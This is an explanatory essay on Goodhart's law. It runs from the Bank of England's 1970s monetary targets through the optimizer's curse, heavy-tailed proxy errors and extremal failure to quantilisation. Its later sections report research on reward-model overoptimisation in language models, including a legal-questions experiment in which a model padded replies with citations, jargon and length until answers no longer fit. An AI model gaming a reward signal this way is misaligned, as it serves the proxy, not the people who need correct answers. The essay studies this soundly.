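# Goodhart's law and choosing interventions when conditions change

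## What did Goodhart observe, and what has his law come to mean?

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people start using it to control something. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked on monetary policy at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. He made the remark, half in jest, in 1975, with central banks and the money supply in mind. People who study schools, public services and machine learning have since adopted it, usually as a warning about numerical targets, and its meaning has changed.

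Suppose someone wants to be healthier. Health is the *goal* (G), the outcome the person cares about. It is hard to observe from day to day, so the person tracks a daily step count instead. The step count is a *proxy* (M), a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. It becomes a *target* once the person resolves to reach 10,000 steps a day. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the person then works to raise the count. Under light pressure, the person might walk to the shops; under heavy pressure, they might keep walking on a sore knee or shake the wrist that wears the device. A *regime* is a set of conditions under which the relation between M and G stays the same. If the person takes up swimming, or the manufacturer changes how the device counts steps, the earlier relation between steps and health no longer holds, even if nobody was trying to raise the count.

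### The equations that stopped working

Around 1970, the Bank of England's goal was, roughly, low inflation, and its proxy was the quantity of money. (Central banks later began targeting inflation itself.) The Bank measured money in two main ways. Narrow money, M1, was cash plus deposits that people could withdraw on demand. Broad money, M3, also included time deposits, which pay interest, among them the very large "wholesale" deposits that companies place with banks.

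In 1970 Goodhart and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, found what looked like a fairly stable relation between each of these quantities and income, prices and interest rates. The Bank disliked the direct controls on lending that the authorities had imposed on the main banks more or less continuously since 1939. If the public's demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could use interest rates instead. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used his work as one argument for dropping the controls.

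Four years later Graham Hacche, an economist at the Bank, checked how the equations had fared. In outline, the equation that Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, used was:

ln M_t = b₀ + b₁ ln Y_t + b₂ ln P_t + b₃ ln(1 + r_t) + γ ln M_{t−1}

Here M is the money stock, Y real income, P the price level, r an interest rate and t the quarter. The last term is there because people adjust their holdings slowly. Each quarter they close a fraction 1 − γ of the gap between the money they hold and the money they want. For M3 the estimate of γ was 0.64, so people closed about 36 per cent of the gap in a quarter and a little over 80 per cent in a year.

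Hacche fitted the equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then used them to predict the next ten quarters. The test was lenient because he supplied the true values of income, prices and interest rates, and even the previous quarter's true money stock, so each forecast had to predict only one quarter's change. If an equation still held, its error should have exceeded two standard errors about one time in twenty. The M3 equation underpredicted growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error exceeded two standard errors. The M1 equation also tended to underpredict, in seven quarters, but only two of its errors were that large. Its standard error was wider (1.35 per cent, against 0.95 for M3), which makes its record look slightly better. But M3 also grew much more than M1, by about 75 per cent against about 20 per cent between the third quarter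 of 1971 and the first of 1974.

His explanation was a banking reform called Competition and Credit Control. In September 1971 it abolished the ceilings on lending, and the big clearing banks gave up their agreement to fix interest rates. Until then they had all paid 2 percentage points below the Bank's own rate on deposit accounts. Now they bid against other banks for large deposits and issued certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank for a set time. The value of certificates that banks had issued to the rest of the private sector rose from about £420 million in the autumn of 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. At times a company with good credit could borrow from one bank, deposit the money at another and earn more interest than it paid. All of this increased M3, but little of the increase meant that anyone was about to spend more. The old equation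 had no term for the interest that money could earn, because in the 1960s the data had shown no such effect.

The pattern of forecast errors fits this explanation well. The forecasts were most accurate for M1, which contains no time deposits. They were next best for households' holdings of M3, which followed the forecasts until early 1973, and very poor for companies' holdings, which included the wholesale money. Canada had passed a similar reform in 1967, and its monetary aggregates then behaved much the same way. Hacche also re-estimated the M3 equation, adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit from late 1971, and the new term was significant and had the right sign. But the other coefficients moved too (the long-run response of M3 to income roughly doubled), and he concluded that the new term could not account for all of the error.

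### Was it the reform or the target?

Goodhart noticed that equations of this kind had failed in many countries in the early 1970s, and that the worst failures almost always involved the measure of money the central bank had chosen to guide policy. On this account, the choice itself helped cause the failure. In Britain, the effect of that choice is hard to separate from the effect of the reform, because M3 was both the officials' preferred measure and the one most exposed to the reform, but the order of events helps to distinguish them.

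Duncan Needham, a historian, has reconstructed it from the archives. Needham, in *The 1981 Budget*, lists these objectives for M3:

| Financial year | Objective for M3 growth | Where it appeared | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971/72 | 3% a quarter | Budget speech | 15% |
| 1972/73 | 20% | Unpublished | 27% |
| 1973/74 | Not more than 15% | Unpublished | 25% |
| 1974/75 | Below growth of nominal GDP | November 1974 Budget | 10% |
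| 1975/76 | Below growth of nominal GDP | Budget speech | 9% |
| 1976/77 | 12% | Statement of 22 July 1976 | 10% |

Needham calls the 20 per cent figure that the Chancellor accepted in March 1972 the first unpublished M3 target, although his article *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73* traces unpublished money supply objectives back to 1971. In November 1974 a Treasury minister was still telling Parliament that a specific figure would bring "undue rigidity" (Hansard, 1974). Needham dates the first published target to July 1976, as does Hotson (2010) in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*. John Fforde, the Bank official who had pushed hardest for the 1971 reform, dated it to that autumn. They probably disagree about what counts as a target. In August 1976 a minister explained that the July figure of 12 per cent was an outcome consistent with the government's aims for inflation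 "rather than a rigid target" (Hansard, 1976). A formal range of 9 to 13 per cent, for the sterling part of M3, followed in December.

These dates are evidence against the idea that targeting broke the relation. Hacche's M3 equation was already off by more than two standard errors in the last quarter of 1971 and the first of 1972, before the 20 per cent target took effect, although the figure of 3 per cent a quarter in the 1971 Budget speech makes this slightly less clear. The relation had broken down years before the Chancellor, Denis Healey, published a target, and Needham finds no econometric evidence behind the number. One Bank director wanted a published target because it would put "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck" on public spending.

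Goodhart had also foreseen the trouble, for the same reason Hacche gave. In February 1971, months before the reform, he warned colleagues that if the Bank kept watching M3 it would "be misled after the structural change by substitution effects", and he argued for M1 instead. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, quotes the note and adds that the advice reached the Treasury only in a muted form. Because he made the prediction in advance, from a mechanism that had nothing to do with targets, it is about as strong as evidence gets in this field. His memoir also puts a large part of the blame on the reform.

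If the reform had caused a single shift, the relation should have settled down again once the banks had adjusted. Economists at the time expected this, but Fforde reports in *Setting monetary objectives* that their optimism "was to prove unfounded". Evidence from other countries also gives Goodhart's observation some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes work by Andersen, who compared several developed economies and found that in each one the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones. That doesn't necessarily mean it behaved worse, however. Central banks had also tended to pick the measure with the best record up to that date, so it was likely to perform somewhat less well afterwards even if nobody reacted to the choice.

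The reform seems to explain most of what happened in Britain in 1971–73, but it was not wholly separate from the attempt at control. Officials had dropped the lending ceilings partly because the equations implied that interest rates would be enough, and they took the 20 per cent figure from the same equations. By acting on a regularity, they changed the conditions under which it had held. Nobody was gaming the target at this stage. The clearing banks wanted market share and had no reason to care about M3.

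### Three wordings

Goodhart stated the law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Bank's *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* (1990) identifies the paper as "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", which appeared in the 1976 conference volume. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

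Goodhart never claimed much for his law. The memoir calls it a "jocular footnote". His fullest look back is *Goodhart's law*, a two-page entry in the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking*, most recently in the second edition (Goodhart, 2025), which many readers will know from a blog repost. He describes the remark there as "a humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "some limited empirical observation". He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's more developed argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes.

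The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, about examinations, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, attributes her sentence to Goodhart, as is now common. A third formulation, from the social scientist Donald Campbell, may be older than Goodhart's. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that the more people rely on a numerical indicator for social decisions, the more attempts there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track.

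The three statements make different claims, though people treat them as interchangeable. Suppose that school examination results have in the past correlated with success at university, and the government starts to fund schools by those results. Goodhart's wording implies that the link between results and later success will tend to weaken. This is a claim about the relation between two quantities, and it allows for exceptions. Strathern's claim is about the measure itself, and implies that the results will no longer show who has learned what. It omits "tend to", so read literally it means that no target can remain a good measure. In Campbell's version, the problem grows as people make more use of the indicator. He also claims, as the others do not, that teaching itself may get worse, because teachers drop whatever the examination leaves out. In terms of the step counter, Goodhart says that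 the link between M and G tends to weaken, Strathern that M stops being informative, and Campbell that the pursuit of M can lower G.

The M3 episode best fits the first of these. After 1971, statisticians could still count deposits, and no one was corrupting the count, but it was no longer related to the things the Bank wanted to infer from it.

### Kinds of failure

None of the three wordings explains why a proxy fails, and the reasons differ enough to call for different remedies. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), proposed that at least four mechanisms were hiding under the one name. Manheim and Garrabrant then defined them more formally:

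- Regressional failure: choosing high values of the proxy also chooses favourable error, so the goal falls short of the score.
- Extremal failure: high values of the proxy lie in a range where the relation seen in ordinary cases no longer holds.
- Causal failure: acting on the proxy does not move the goal, because their correlation did not run through the thing acted on.
- Adversarial failure: other agents, with aims of their own, change what they do because someone is using the proxy.

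Several of these can occur at once. A fifth case is *outside change*, a change in the relation between proxy and goal that pursuit of the proxy did not cause, like the manufacturer's new way of counting steps. Whether this falls under Goodhart's law is disputed. Manheim and Garrabrant exclude it because they define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the relation to collapse. On Hacche's account, though, much of what happened to M3 was outside change, so the episode that gave the law its name would be a borderline case or fall outside the law.

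## Why does the option with the best score usually disappoint?

Regressional failure can occur whenever someone picks the option that scores highest on a proxy with some error. Central banks that targeted the measure of money with the best record were vulnerable to it, because the best record is partly due to luck.

Manheim and Garrabrant model it as:

M = G + error

An option can score highly because it is good or because random error raised its score, and the top scorers usually benefit from both. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most fundamental Goodhart effect and write that "it cannot be avoided", because selecting for high scores on any inexact measure also selects for favourable error.

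### How far to mark down a score

Suppose that G and the error are independent and that both follow normal distributions centred on zero. The expected goal value of an option with score M is then:

E[G given M] = M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(error))

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between options. It is also the slope of the best straight-line prediction of G from M, which is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the error is independent of G, the covariance equals var(G), and the variance of M is var(G) plus the variance of the error. If half the variation in scores is error, we should expect half of any score to be error.

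Take two options from a pool in which true values have a variance of 1:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 4 |
| Error variance | 1 | 4 |
| Share of the score to keep | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Expected goal value | 1.5 | 0.8 |

A is the better choice even though B has the better score. B would need a score of 7.5 to be as good a choice as A. A could still turn out worse, since the formula gives only an average, but the chance that A is truly better is about 73 per cent.

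The ranking reverses only because the errors are uneven. If both options had an error variance of 1, their expected values would be 1.5 and 2, and B would stay ahead. Equal error shrinks every estimate by the same fraction, so the decision-maker makes the same choice as before and merely expects less from it. (If the average option is worth something other than zero, the estimates shrink towards that average instead.)

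### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this kind of disappointment the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated studies. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who always picks the highest expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.56 with two to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. A textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 for thirty options.

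Identical options are the worst case, because there is no better option for the estimates to find. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ. The disappointments they first printed for this case were too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them:

| Gap between options (Δ) | Chance of picking the best | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected |
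|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. The correction matters because a gap of one standard deviation removes only about a third of the disappointment, even though it looks comfortable.

The curse does not depend on normally distributed errors, as Ben-Haim proves in two steps. Call the chosen option i and the option with the highest true value j. The overestimate of i is its score minus its true value. Since j's true value is at least as high as i's, the overestimate is at least i's score minus j's true value. Since i has the highest score, that difference is at least j's score minus j's true value, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the average overestimate of the chosen option cannot be negative.

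The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' estimates share the same errors. If every plan for developing an oil field uses the same estimate of how much oil is there, a mistake in that estimate raises or lowers all their scores together and favours none of them. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, so the option with the higher estimate is overrated that often. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it is overrated 50 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is zero.

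### What the correction needs

In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the analyst sets a prior, a probability distribution for the true values, before seeing the estimates. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the estimates, taking into account how accurate the estimates are, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. When the distributions are normal, this gives the shrinkage formula above. A 2007 article on decision trees used much the same method, as one of its authors recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). It drew three citations in twenty years.

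The remedy works because it gives the manager a figure that is right on average across options with the same estimate. An unbiased estimate is right on average across repeated studies of an option with a given true value, but the manager knows only the estimate, not the true value. Once the figure takes account of everything the manager has seen, picking the option with the highest figure adds no bias. The correction removes the disappointment but doesn't guarantee the best option, so some of the loss from choosing with imperfect information remains.

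The correction also needs a prior and an error variance, and Ben-Haim asks where these would come from. If there are many similar options, var(G) can be estimated by subtracting the error variance from the variance of their scores, but this still requires knowing the error variance. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a 2019 essay on choosing between charities, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood.

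GiveWell, which ranks charitable programmes by cost-effectiveness, has to decide how much to discount trial results. A trial in Kenya found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their adult income by about 10 per cent. GiveWell had thought an effect of about 1 per cent plausible and, after informal Bayesian reasoning, settled on 1.4 per cent. In the formula, that amounts to giving the trial a weight of only about 4 per cent, as if the variance of its error were more than twenty times the variance of the plausible effects. By contrast, GiveWell applies little or no discount to the trials of seasonal malaria drugs. Such uneven discounts can change a ranking, but GiveWell acknowledges in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) that it doesn't know whether they are right, because it never observes the true effects.

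Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for critics, suggested ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of each programme's estimated range. GiveWell replied that its inputs were already conservative, so this would correct for the same error twice. That seems right if GiveWell has lowered its inputs enough. If it hasn't, a pessimistic ranking would at least counter the remaining optimism.

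### When past errors are no guide

An estimate corrected for noise can still be wrong when conditions change. GiveWell explains that the Kenyan children had unusually heavy worm infections, partly because of an El Niño during the experiment, and that children with fewer worms have less to gain from treatment. GiveWell (2017) therefore described two separate discounts, each of roughly a factor of ten, one for lighter infections elsewhere and one for doubts about the evidence. Shrinkage could account only for the doubts. Even a trial large enough to eliminate noise would have overstated the effect of deworming in places with fewer worms.

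Changed conditions can also make the correction wrong. Suppose the error variance of 1 for option A came from past experience, but the true figure is now 5. An analyst who uses the old figure still expects 1.5 from A. The right answer is now 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.8 expected from B, so the analyst's corrected ranking is wrong. Across many options, the analyst might notice that scores had become more scattered. But scores also scatter more when the options themselves differ more, and that would call for less shrinkage. The analyst can't tell from the scores alone which has happened, so someone has to wait for outcomes or measure the error again.

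### Why the tails matter

If the error is normally distributed, choosing options with higher scores keeps helping, though each extra point of score brings less than a point of progress toward the goal. This can fail if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a result for each case. They model selection as keeping every option that scores above a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit, and they assume that goal and error are independent. In the light-tailed case, given that the error exceeds t, the chance that it also exceeds t + 1 must go to zero as t grows. Normally distributed error meets this condition. If the goal also has a finite average and no upper limit, the expected goal of the selected options rises without limit as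 the threshold rises.

In the heavy-tailed case, the error must be "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The goal's tail must also be thinner than the error's by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions, very strict selection does no better than choosing at random, because the expected goal value of the selected options falls back to the average of the whole pool.

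A high correlation between score and goal in ordinary data gives little protection against disappointment when only the top scores are selected. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the score as a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 plus an independent error with a heavy (power-law) tail. In their illustration, the standard deviation of the error is 1/256 of the goal's, so the overall correlation between score and goal is above 0.9999. As selection tightens, the expected goal first rises, then starts to fall at roughly the top 1 in 256, dropping back towards one half, its value with no selection.

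If errors follow a power law, an error that exceeds some amount x will on average exceed it by a margin proportional to x. A weak option needs a larger error than a strong one to pass the threshold, so when it does pass, it tends to pass by more. Among the options that pass, the weaker ones therefore tend to have higher scores. If errors are exponential, the average overshoot is the same for every x, and the expected goal levels off.

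El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb. With a correlation of 0.9, one should select no more strictly than the top 49 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. This is far too strict as a general rule. When the goal has a power-law tail as well, the trouble in their illustration starts only at about the top one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail of the two, the score becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter.

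Selecting options by score can do worse on average than picking at random only if the error in the scores depends on the options' goal values. If the error is independent, an option with a higher goal value needs less luck to pass any threshold, so the options that pass are at least as good on average as the whole pool, even when the error is heavy-tailed.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. As the score threshold for selection rises, the selected options are increasingly those with very large errors, and their expected goal falls towards zero. The paper finds that it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This is surprising, but it happens because the versions are compared at the same threshold. The tail makes no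 difference when they are compared at the same share of options selected: the top 1 in 10,000 has an expected goal of about 1/10,000 in every version.

Normally distributed error can also do harm if it depends strongly enough on the goal. If option B's error has a covariance of −1.5 with the goal, each extra point of score predicts a quarter of a point less of the goal. But such a proxy correlates negatively with the goal even in ordinary data, so a simple check would expose it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more worrying case, in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of the goal, so the proxy passes the usual checks. Only the tail of the error varies with the goal. It is heaviest where the goal is worst, so the expected goal falls without limit as selection becomes more extreme.

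The two papers name these outcomes differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang base their names mostly on the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation goes to zero and strong if it turns negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi focus mainly on what happens to the goal, and they add a "benign" form, in which the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum.

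| Case | Expected goal under extreme selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal and error, independent | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Goal between 0 and 1, power-law error, independent | Returns to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Error with its heaviest tail where the goal is worst | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

The later names are more useful to someone who cares about the goal, because the finalists can still be better than average as a group even when score and goal are negatively correlated among them.

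It is unclear how often real errors have heavy tails, and ordinary data are poorly suited to finding out because the extreme values that matter are rare. Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One reward model's scores for 16,000 generated texts were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed error, though the researchers doubt that the error is independent of quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats the strong form of Goodhart's law as the plausible default for AI systems under heavy optimisation. The theorems show only what follows from particular tails and particular kinds of dependence, so they don't establish that default.

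### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list of mechanisms, argues that the term "Goodhart's law" should cover only failures beyond the error that any imperfect measure has. Height is an imperfect guide to skill at basketball, so a team that recruits by height alone will miss the best player. But if seven-foot players are still better on average than slightly shorter ones, the relationship between height and skill has not collapsed among the tallest players.

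Manheim replied in the comments by pointing to his paper with Garrabrant, which counts regressional failure as a collapse of the relation under optimisation. The relation does weaken in one sense. If goal and error are normal with equal variance, the correlation between score and goal is 0.71 across the whole pool but only about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent. The essay anticipates this point and reasonably sets it aside. The correlation falls because the top scores are so close together, but each extra point of score still predicts half a point of goal.

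When the error is normally distributed, the objection succeeds against Goodhart's own wording. Strathern's wording fits a little better, since the scores do become a poor way to choose among finalists. When the error is heavy-tailed, the relation seen at ordinary scores fails at high ones. This is close to extremal failure, although selection reveals the failure rather than causing it. The label matters less than the remedy, which differs between cases. If the error is normal and independent of the goal, the right response is to mark the scores down and still take the highest. If the error has a heavy tail or depends on the goal, selecting less strictly may be better.

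## Why does a reliable measure fail when it is pushed beyond its usual range?

Height may well predict skill at basketball up to seven feet, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In an extremal failure like this one, the usual relation between the proxy (height) and the goal (skill at basketball) no longer holds at high values of the proxy.

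Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of this failure. In the first, model insufficiency, the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but people have learned only a simplified version of it from a limited range of cases. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and optimizing for the proxy leads to choices outside that stretch, where the curvature matters. In the second, a change in regime, the relation itself changes beyond some threshold, so even someone who had learned it perfectly for ordinary cases would be wrong about extreme ones.

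Their two wind-speed examples belong to the second form. In one, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so a reading at the top of the scale goes with more damage than the usual relation implies. The other example uses height to estimate wind speed. The atmospheric boundary layer is the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects the flow of air. Above it, the wind itself behaves differently, so the relation between height and wind speed changes.

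### A curve that looks straight

Suppose the true relation is G = M − 0.05M², and M was between 0 and 2 in every past case. In that range, the line G = M overestimates G by at most 0.2, or 10 per cent of its forecast. In the last column below, the true curve also includes a small cubic term.

| M | Line: M | True curve: M − 0.05M² | Rival curve: M − 0.05M² + 0.0025M³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
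| 2 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The goal peaks at M = 10 and is back to zero at M = 20, where the line forecasts 20.

The number of past cases needed to detect the bend in advance depends on how noisy the data are and how wide a range they cover. With perfectly accurate data, three cases would be enough to show that the relation was not a straight line. But if other influences on G add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, about as large as the spread of G across the ordinary range, it would take about 4,500 cases, spread evenly between 0 and 2, before the estimated bend was typically two standard errors from zero. If the cases had ranged from 0 to 8, about 18 would have been enough.

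Even 4,500 cases would give little information about where the peak is. The plausible values for the coefficient of M² would run from about 0 to −0.1, which puts the peak anywhere from M = 5 upwards, or nowhere. The rival curve is even harder to rule out, because it stays within 0.02 of the true curve up to M = 2, but it never turns down. So ordinary data could have shown that the straight line was only an approximation, but not how far it was safe to go. If the relation had changed abruptly at M = 5, cases below 2 could not have revealed the change.

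### How this differs from regressional failure

The result in the quadratic example doesn't depend on luck. Everyone who chooses M = 20 gets exactly zero, however carefully they measured M. Reducing every score by the same fraction, which corrects for ordinary noise, doesn't help either, because M = 20 still has the highest score.

Garrabrant points out that extremal failure disappears when the proxy M and the goal G are jointly normal, but regressional failure remains. For jointly normal variables, the average value of G at each value of M lies on a straight line, so a slope learned from ordinary cases also holds for extreme ones.

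Extremal failure returns if the possible options are limited. Suppose M and G are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 1, except that no option can have M² + G² above 25. Someone who picks the highest M from a small sample will usually get a high G as well, about 0.8 times M. In a vast sample, the highest M will be close to 5, where the limit forces G to be close to zero. This can't be detected from the correlation across the whole pool, because hardly any options lie near the limit.

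### Measuring the rise and fall

In machine learning, researchers can watch this failure happen while controlling how strongly they optimise the measure. Reward models score a language model's answers and are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, so their scores are a proxy for human judgement. Checking those scores against real people throughout would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the goal. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

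The researchers optimized for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, step by step, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The measure of pressure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the simple case of accepting only answers from some subset, where the divergence is minus the logarithm of the chance that an ordinary answer falls in that subset. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

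Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the change in gold score, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α controls the early gains and β controls the later decline. The first curve has the same form as the quadratic example, with d in place of M. It peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. So extrapolation can work when the curve has the right form.

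Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less under heavy optimization. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Using a larger language model made almost no difference to where the gold score peaked.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy, but it didn't. They suggest, for example, that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would learn to score them higher, and would keep doing so even when extra length no longer helped. Heavy-tailed error could also produce a fall, so the shape of the curve doesn't establish the cause. The experiment also doesn't account for any gap between the gold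 model's scores and what people want.

### Other shapes

Selecting harder on an inaccurate proxy does not always improve the goal at first and then worsen it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the goal plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy ranks the options in the same order as the goal, so more selection never does harm.

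Experiments from 2026 found different patterns in the gold score as the proxy rose. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a clear rise and fall in the gold score of models trained to satisfy written lists of criteria. On medical questions, it peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 of training and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72 per cent. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), the gold score levelled off instead of falling, even though 41 to 66 per cent of the final gain in the proxy did not correspond to any gold reward.

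In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) had a language model answer yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero, with no initial rise.

That line is flat despite a large change in the model's answers, because the true reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model got 50 per cent of the test questions right and 40 per cent wrong, for an average reward of 0.1. After training, it got 7 per cent right and 4 per cent wrong and gave no usable answer to the rest, for an average of about 0.03.

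The likely cause is a limit on reply length. The model was instructed to put the answer at the end of each reply, and the software cut replies off at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the proxy rewarded length beyond that limit, replies grew until there was no room left for the answer. A longer reply could still contain an answer below the limit but not above it, so this part of the failure resembles a change in regime. It is not a clean case of extremal failure, though, because the proxy didn't measure correctness. Sahoo and Shenk trained the model only once and can't yet say whether it had also learned to avoid answering. Testing it again with a higher limit would help settle that.

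How far a proxy can usefully be optimized also depends on how much data it was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K, the KL divergence allowed, or of log C, where C is the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The useful amount of KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 6 nats. The predicted growth with data fitted the results closely, but for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. It is therefore better established that the gain grows slowly with data than that it follows the square root of log C.

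### Choosing at random from the top

If a proxy fails because it is optimized too strongly, one remedy is to optimize it less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that this can work in principle. However little information about the goal a proxy can carry, some proxy improves on the starting level if the agent using it is constrained enough. It is hard to know how much constraint is enough.

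Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called quantilising, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The decision-maker starts with a base distribution of options, such as the things people ordinarily do, and ranks them by proxy score. The decision-maker then picks at random from the top fraction q rather than taking the highest-scoring option, with each option's chance proportional to how common it is in the base distribution.

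If an option is picked at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. Suppose people ordinarily choose some disastrous option once in 10,000 times. Picking at random from the top 1 per cent raises that to at most once in 100, even if nobody knows which option is disastrous. Someone who always took the highest-scoring option would choose the disastrous one every time if it ranked first.

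A quantiliser's drawback is that it can't choose options outside its base. In the quadratic example, with ordinary options spread evenly between 0 and 2, picking from the top 10 per cent gives an average G of about 1.7. That is higher than the ordinary average of 0.9, but the quantiliser can't reach the peak at M = 10, where G is 5.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) writes the goal as the proxy score plus a part that the proxy doesn't measure. The guarantee assumes that this unmeasured part lowers the goal by at most k on average under the base distribution. If the unmeasured part is never positive, a quantiliser's expected goal is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. If it can be positive but never exceeds c, this lower bound falls by a further c(1 − q)/q.

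The guarantee fails if the unmeasured part of an option's value has no upper limit. A few ordinary options with huge unmeasured benefits could keep the average of the base distribution acceptable even if most of the top-scoring options caused unmeasured harm. If the unmeasured part has no lower limit either, only copying the base distribution comes with any guarantee.

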